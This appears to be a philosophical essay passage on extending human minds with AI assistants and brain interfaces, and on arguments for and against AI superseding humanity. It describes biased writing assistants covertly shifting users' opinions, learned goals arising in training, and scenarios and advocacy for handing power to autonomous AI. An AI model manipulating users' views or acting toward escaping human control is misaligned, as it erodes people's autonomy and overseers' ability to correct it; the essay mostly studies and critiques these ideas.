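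In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied the idea to current AI. He argued that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological parts. Downes (2025) quotes him saying that people will routinely extend their minds with personalised AI, as long as what is stored outside the brain is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an AI assistant. If it only stores addresses, it counts as part of his mind as easily as the notebook did. But suppose Otto also asks it what to do on Saturday, and it proposes several exhibitions, ranks them and drafts a message inviting Inga to the first one.

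It is accessible, but its reliability is more doubtful, because it might rank the exhibitions differently tomorrow, and the company that runs it can change the model overnight. According to New Scientist, Clark himself worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when a power cut or cyberattack takes those services down.

The assistant fails the condition about earlier acceptance, because Otto has never seen this ranking before. This matters little, since Inga's new ideas would fail it too. More importantly, Inga's ideas for Saturday come from her own tastes and history, while the assistant's ranking also depends on weights that a company trained for millions of users.

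The condition of trust causes the most problems. The less Otto checks the assistant, the better it qualifies as part of his mind, but the less say he has in what he does on Saturday. Anyone who can edit a notebook that its owner trusts can also change what the owner remembers. In a 2019 experiment that New Scientist describes, volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

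*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places generative AI somewhere between intention and extension, and discusses risks involving authenticity and creative atrophy. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind, which belongs to one person, with distributed cognition, in which several people and tools share the work. Otto and his assistant may be closer to a small team than to a single mind.

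Turner and Schneider point out that how we describe Otto and his AI assistant affects whether he counts as independent. If the assistant is part of his own thinking, he isn't relying on anything outside himself. But if somebody else can rewrite part of his mind, he is independent only by definition. It's better to ask who decides what Otto and the assistant do together, and the answer depends partly on whether the assistant has goals.

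### If the machine part has no goals

If the AI contributes no goals, all the merged mind's goals come from the human. Those goals govern what the mind does only if she can direct a machine that may be doing nearly all the thinking. The machine's size alone doesn't prevent this, since one person can steer an oil tanker. But she has to know roughly what the machine is going to do and be able to redirect it.

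Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans for her week and shows her three. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of selection. She picks one of the three, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The AI does the other 8.4 bits, or about 84% of the selecting.

She may still be in charge. If she asked for the cheapest plans and the AI ranked them by price, her instruction determined all 8.4 bits, and she can check a few prices to make sure. If she asked for good plans and no one specified what counts as good, the standard came from training, which makes it close to a learned goal. So the claim that an AI part has no goals is safest for narrow jobs in which people define success.

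Bashkansky, who hopes to connect people to AI with a headband, gives an example of how an AI might fill in what people leave out. In her account of a morning in 2027, she makes coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch the next day. The AI picks up the thought, decides it would be prudent to update one of her graphs before then, and starts work. She may well be glad, but she never decided to have it done. She expects that by 2030 AI models will take in her encoded thoughts directly, without first turning them into text. That would let her send mental images, but she would no longer have a written message to read and correct.

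### If the machine part has learned goals

If training has given the AI goals, merging brings them into the person's mind, as with the implant that let its owner speak Hungarian. Someone using a separate chatbot can check for a bias like Claude's towards Anthropic by changing the company's name in the question and comparing the answers. In a merged mind, the person might experience the same bias as a hunch that Anthropic is a sound investment, and would have no transcripts to compare.

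Merging might also turn a tendency that began as an accident of training into a goal that someone endorses and has a stake in. An AI on its own may never examine its goals, and may not be worse off when they fail. Lena can examine a goal, find reasons for it and adopt it, and she can be miserable when it fails.

Lena's endorsement may not be enough to make the goal hers, because the AI would supply many of the thoughts she uses to judge it. The same problem arises with designers who can instil both a goal and its endorsement. Lena's friends influence her goals too, but they don't supply the thoughts she uses to judge their advice.

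Lena could partly address this by writing down what she wants before the merger, then disconnecting the AI for a few weeks some months later to compare her goals with the list. If a new goal fades while the AI is off, it probably depended on the machine. If it remains, she may have made it her own, or the AI may have changed her in a way that outlasts the connection. Experiments with writing software suggest that such a lasting change is realistic.

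### What writing assistants do to opinions

AI writing assistants already suggest words while people are still deciding what to say. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects the way people write. The researchers asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a participant stopped typing for about two seconds, an assistant suggested how to continue. The researchers had told the assistant to take one side, which the participants learned only afterwards. After writing, each participant watched a replay and explained what they had been thinking.

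Many participants said the suggestions arrived before they had finished forming a thought, so they stopped composing and began judging whether they agreed. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position and "was fine with it". A third tried to type too fast for the assistant to interrupt. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything they didn't like.

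Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 earlier writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that people would write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly from the assistant. The AI influenced people's ideas as well as their choice of words.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), also from April, compared how readers saw the same writers through their own words and through AI-assisted text that the writers had edited and approved. The AI assistance distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. People most often propose final approval as the safeguard for keeping humans in charge, but in this study it didn't ensure that the text represented the person who approved it.

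A month earlier, a Cornell-led team had reported that biased autocomplete changes what people think. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, more than 2,500 people took part in experiments on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Their views moved towards the AI's position, more than when people read prewritten arguments. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that even participants who used none of the suggested text shifted their views. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not help.

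AI can also change simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in December 2024, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Some of these changes were reasonable, since participants had heard that the AI was trained for the task.

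AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants in the earliest of these experiments didn't notice the assistant's bias. Mor Naaman of Cornell, one of the researchers, said that writing with AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". Naaman also worked on the autocomplete experiments and on *Reactive Writers*, which reuses writing sessions from the 2023 project, so these results are not fully independent.

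There are other reasons not to read too much into them. The researchers usually made the AI biased on purpose, and a person could change her mind about fracking without changing her goals in life, such as what she wants for her children. But the participants could see the software on a screen and ignore it. An interface that responded to half-formed thoughts would reach people even earlier in their thinking, and they would have more trouble telling its suggestions from their own ideas.

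### Feeling in control of a brain interface

Researchers know much less about how people experience control over a brain-computer interface. In a 2015 experiment, Nathan Evans and colleagues let volunteers control a display with their brain activity and sometimes changed what it showed. Volunteers generally felt less in control when the display differed from what the computer had decoded. But when they were controlling the interface badly, they could feel more in control if the change corrected their mistake, even though the computer was then contributing more to the result.

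This matters for decoders that use a language model to turn a poor signal into a fluent sentence. The user's feeling of control does no harm if the sentence is what she meant, but, like the people who wrote with the biased assistant, she may feel just as much in control when it is only something she is willing to accept.

People can also come to feel that an implant is part of them without having any control over what happens to it. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of approaching seizures, and she felt that she and the device had become one. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she wanted to keep it.

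Researchers could test control directly by having a decoder occasionally shift a user's sentences towards one opinion and counting how many of the shifts she catches. She would consent to the experiment but not know when the shifts would happen. If she missed most of them and still reported full control, then asking people with merged minds whether they are in charge would reveal very little.

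## The case for and against being superseded by AI

Someone who thinks that merging would kill Lena could refuse the operation and still expect machines to take the lead. In supersession, AI succeeds humans as the leading form of intelligence without anyone merging with it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two camps on this basis. One wants people to become posthuman, for instance through uploading. The other, the successionists, would build independent machines that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres opposes both and expects biological humans to die out either way.

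AI could supersede humanity without causing its extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a milder version that people in San Francisco call *handover*, in which humanity survives in comfort but a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes.

### Mind children, worthy successors and bootloaders

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for succession in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture had come to matter more. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would no longer need human bodies to carry it. Those machines would be humanity's children, descended from its ideas instead of its genes, and they would go their own way while humans faded. He also allowed for merging, describing how a robot surgeon might move a human mind into a computer, but his argument for succession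 doesn't depend on it.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should plan for succession instead of resisting it. At a conference in 2023, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. He set out his reasoning two years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

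1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Augmented humans might be people who have merged with AI, so his argument doesn't support being superseded over merging.

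He also encouraged people to be proud of it. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas he expects designers to understand the minds they make and so be able to improve them. His expectation doesn't fit today's AI very well, since developers have to investigate a trained network to find out what it learned.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, organised a symposium about creating a *worthy successor*, an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). He has said that such an AI must have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. He uses "autopoiesis" more loosely than biologists do, to mean roughly an ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes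 him as arguing that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could be "just a tool for us", Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Elon Musk at first feared that AI would supersede humans. In a 2014 post, reprinted in Ginevra Davis's Arena Magazine essay *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a start-up program, and Altman later used the same comparison. In an October 2026 post, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces this post and the reaction of the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took it to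 mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

A December interview with Musk, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), doesn't fit that reading well. He expects millions of times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, but he says humans shouldn't step aside, partly because nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. His favorite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people, so humans would live comfortably but still be superseded.

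Davis is more sympathetic to the idea of being a bootloader. She points out that people often prepare the way for others, as immigrants did when they arrived at Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to go, and mostly hoped to live in the new country themselves. Even if humans build superintelligence, that doesn't show it is their purpose, because nobody designed them for it as a programmer designs a bootloader.

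### Surpassing people and having aims of one's own

The full case for welcoming supersession depends on four claims: that AI will surpass humans, that it will pursue its own goals, that power will pass to it, and that this would be good.

The first of these has the most support. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that human ability isn't the upper limit for AI. They note that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress may be slower in governing a country, which doesn't have fixed rules or a clear winner, but it's hard to name a human ability that no machine could ever match. Sutton considers language models a dead end because they don't keep learning from experience, yet he thinks some other kind of AI will reach that level. "Inevitable" doesn't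 mean soon, though. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had earlier put the chance of something like human-level general AI by 2040 at one in two.

People who expect succession disagree about whether AI already has goals of its own. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, Sutton thinks language models have no substantive goals, which is closer to Suleyman's view than to MIRI's. The CoinRun agent and the attack on Hugging Face are evidence that training can produce goals nobody chose, but they don't show that every superintelligence must have such goals. Bengio's Predictor would be a counterexample if LawZero can build it.

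If the tool view is right, AI could outlast humans but would not take their place. If humans died out and their machines kept running, the online shop's agent might go on calculating postage for parcels that nobody would ever send, much as a sprinkler on a timer keeps watering the lawn after the family has moved away.

A learned goal changes this picture less than one might expect. If the agent had learned to satisfy its checker, a superintelligent version might be very dangerous, and might even cause human extinction. But few people would regard a machine whose goal is to pass postage tests as humanity's heir. Moravec's children and Faggella's worthy successor would need something closer to endorsed goals, or goals with a stake. The evidence from current systems therefore gives people more reason to fear being superseded than to look forward to it.

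### How power could pass to machines

Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things gain power is plausible when we compare one species with another. Musk says that a superintelligence might watch human wars and alliances the way people watch rival groups of chimpanzees. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs were probably better at reasoning than most politicians, but politicians decided how to use the bombs.

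The claim also depends on whether AI has goals of its own. If it has none, it could be far more intelligent than anyone alive, and the power would still go to whoever gave it instructions. If it does have goals, Bostrom's argument about resources applies, because more power would help it achieve almost any of them.

People might also hand power over willingly. Human supervision slows AI down, as Gwern argued, so companies and armies that give their systems more freedom may outcompete those that don't. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo also quotes someone at a large AI company who doesn't want this outcome but sees no other option once superintelligence exists.

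It's hard to tell how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November. Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that whatever the companies say they want, they have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

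That alternative would require governments to cooperate, and Sutton's first premise is that they share no view of how to run the world. But they can cooperate without one. Governments that disagreed about nearly everything still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because the rewards for breaking an agreement are much larger and there is no cheap substitute. That difficulty makes succession more likely, but "inevitable" is too strong because governments could still decide to prevent it.

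### A Disneyland without children

Even if machines gain power and use it for their own ends, their civilisation might contain no one who feels anything. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "Disneyland without children", a society with astonishing technology and nobody there to benefit from it.

He explained how competition could lead there. One company might employ digital minds that enjoy music and like to chat, while another removes everything from its digital workers that doesn't earn money. The second company could do the same work for less, so it would grow and others would copy it. If feeling uses computing power and brings in no income, it could disappear in the same way, without anyone deciding to get rid of it.

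Nobody knows whether feeling can be removed from a mind without also removing thinking. If feeling comes with certain kinds of thinking, as Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons suggests, companies couldn't remove it and keep that thinking. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, a digital civilisation would have no feeling to remove.

| What outlasts humans | It feels something | It feels nothing |
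|---|---|---|
| Machines with only assigned goals | Minds that may suffer or enjoy themselves while following old orders | Equipment that nobody has switched off |
| Machines with goals of their own | A possible successor, good or bad | Bostrom's Disneyland |

Some philosophers would object to the last cell. If desires can be satisfied without experience, as *AI Wellbeing* argues, then an unfeeling civilisation that got everything it wanted would have gone well in some respect. Most people would probably still consider it a poor replacement for humanity.

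Consciousness may not be enough either. *Should The Future Be Human?* adds that successors would be more acceptable if they were clearly many distinct individuals and if they cared about art, philosophy and discovery. Almost any goal would produce some of these interests. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it would have no obvious reason to write music.

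Patel raised a more basic objection with Sutton, who had said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis because they were family. He's right, and if people can adopt or drop kinship with AI as they like, as Sutton's remark implies, then kinship is a weak reason to give AI the world. Moravec's comparison with children has another weakness. Children take over because their parents grow old and die, but humanity as a whole doesn't age, so machines that replaced it would also replace the human children who would otherwise have come next.

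Sutton replied, in part, that the present is bad enough to make change worth the risk. Patel said he would want to know what kind of change it was, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar should have asked the same before joining the Bolsheviks. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

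Faggella's view avoids part of this objection, because he would reject a successor that was merely powerful. But somebody would have to check whether the AI was worthy before giving up control, and there is no accepted test for consciousness, the trait that matters most. In a discussion of *The memetics of AI successionism*, a commenter summarized the worry as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". With most inventions, people can correct such a mistake afterwards, but the people who made this one might no longer be in charge.

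### Whether it is prejudice to prefer humans

Musk traces the founding of OpenAI partly to a quarrel at his birthday party in Napa Valley. He told Google co-founder Larry Page that they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

The charge of *speciesism* deserves a serious answer. Philosophers who write about animals use the word to mean giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. If a machine could suffer as a person does, ignoring its suffering because it is made of silicon looks like the same mistake.

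One answer is that people can prefer a human future for reasons that aren't about species. Humans are certainly conscious, and they love one another and make things they find beautiful. Someone who values these traits wherever they occur, and doubts that the machines would have them, isn't prejudiced. This answer fails if the machines turn out to have all of them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different answer in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. He thought that anyone who agreed to help them would have misunderstood what ethics is for, because human values are part of human life and people don't have to justify their existence to a higher authority. He thought people should ask, "Whose side are you on?", which is almost exactly what Musk asked Page. But members of any powerful group could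 say the same about outsiders. Loyalty can justify refusing to be replaced, as it can justify saving one's own child first, but it doesn't justify cruelty to machines.

Equal consideration doesn't require replacing anyone. People who want equal weight for the interests of pigs ask farmers to stop harming them, but don't ask for pigs to replace humans. To argue from equal consideration to replacement, a successionist needs a further principle, such as that only total happiness matters. Suppose the electricity that keeps a town of 10,000 people comfortable could run a million digital minds, each as happy as one of the townspeople. By that principle, replacing the town would make things a hundred times better. But the principle also implies that the townspeople should be replaced by happier humans, and most people would take this as a reason to reject it.

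Successionists could also build their million minds somewhere else and leave the town alone. Torres thinks such coexistence is implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. Posthumans might see humans that way, but it depends on what they care about. People keep nature reserves for animals that do nothing for the economy, though they have also wiped out many species that were in the way.

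### Kind masters

Being superseded by AI poses a problem even if the machines are benevolent. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party. According to Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests. This is true even if it never interferes. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Free citizens, by contrast, can look one another in the eye because none of them has to please another to be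 safe.

Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a friendly one that acted only in people's interests, or asked them first and carried out what they decided, would leave them dependent on its goodwill from the start, because they would have no remedy if it stopped listening.

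Sparrow thinks that even a guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm anyone isn't enough for people to be free, if it could harm them if it wanted to. Freedom would require a machine that was unable to form that wish. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with the limit would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what people need.

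This seems too strict in one respect, because a friend who could easily hurt you but never would doesn't make you unfree in any way most people would mind. But other people and the law can restrain a friend, and nothing would restrain the machine. Sutton raises the more practical doubt that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, or even over their own governments. A kind machine might well be an improvement for someone living under a dictator, but dictators can fall, and their subjects' children may be free. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat and not a promise.

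His argument assumes that the machine has a will of its own. If the tool view is right, a superintelligence could not dominate people any more than a tank can, and the people who controlled it would be the masters.

### Who would own the future, and who has agreed to it

That possibility is close to Torres's objection in The Nation in July 2026. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and who would be allowed to join them, and answers that billionaires would reserve the digital afterlife for themselves, as they already keep to gated communities and private bunkers.

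This prediction is open to doubt. Mobile phones were once for the rich, and a company that could sell immortality to billions of customers would have a strong reason to do so. The question about ownership is harder to answer. An uploaded person would depend on somebody's computers for every thought, and the owner could raise the rent, edit her or switch her off. Cheap access would make this problem more common. Torres was writing about people who enter the digital world, but the same question arises if that world contains only machines. A few owners could rule through machines that have no goals of their own. If the machines do have their own goals, the owners might soon lose control and end up in the same position as everyone else.

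*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares people who want AI to replace humanity to the eugenicists of the twentieth century, who wanted some groups within the human species to prevail over others. Torres thinks replacing the whole species is more radical. The comparison is fair insofar as both rank kinds of beings and let the higher kind replace the lower. It's less fair to Sutton, who told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, whereas eugenicists had many people sterilised by force.

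But so far hardly anyone has agreed to be superseded. Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want a superintelligence to take over. That is rhetoric, not a survey result, though Williams also describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public. Successionists may hope that people will change their minds once they understand the proposal. If Sutton means what he says about consent, successionists would have to find out whether people agree before building the successor, while those who refuse could still stop it.
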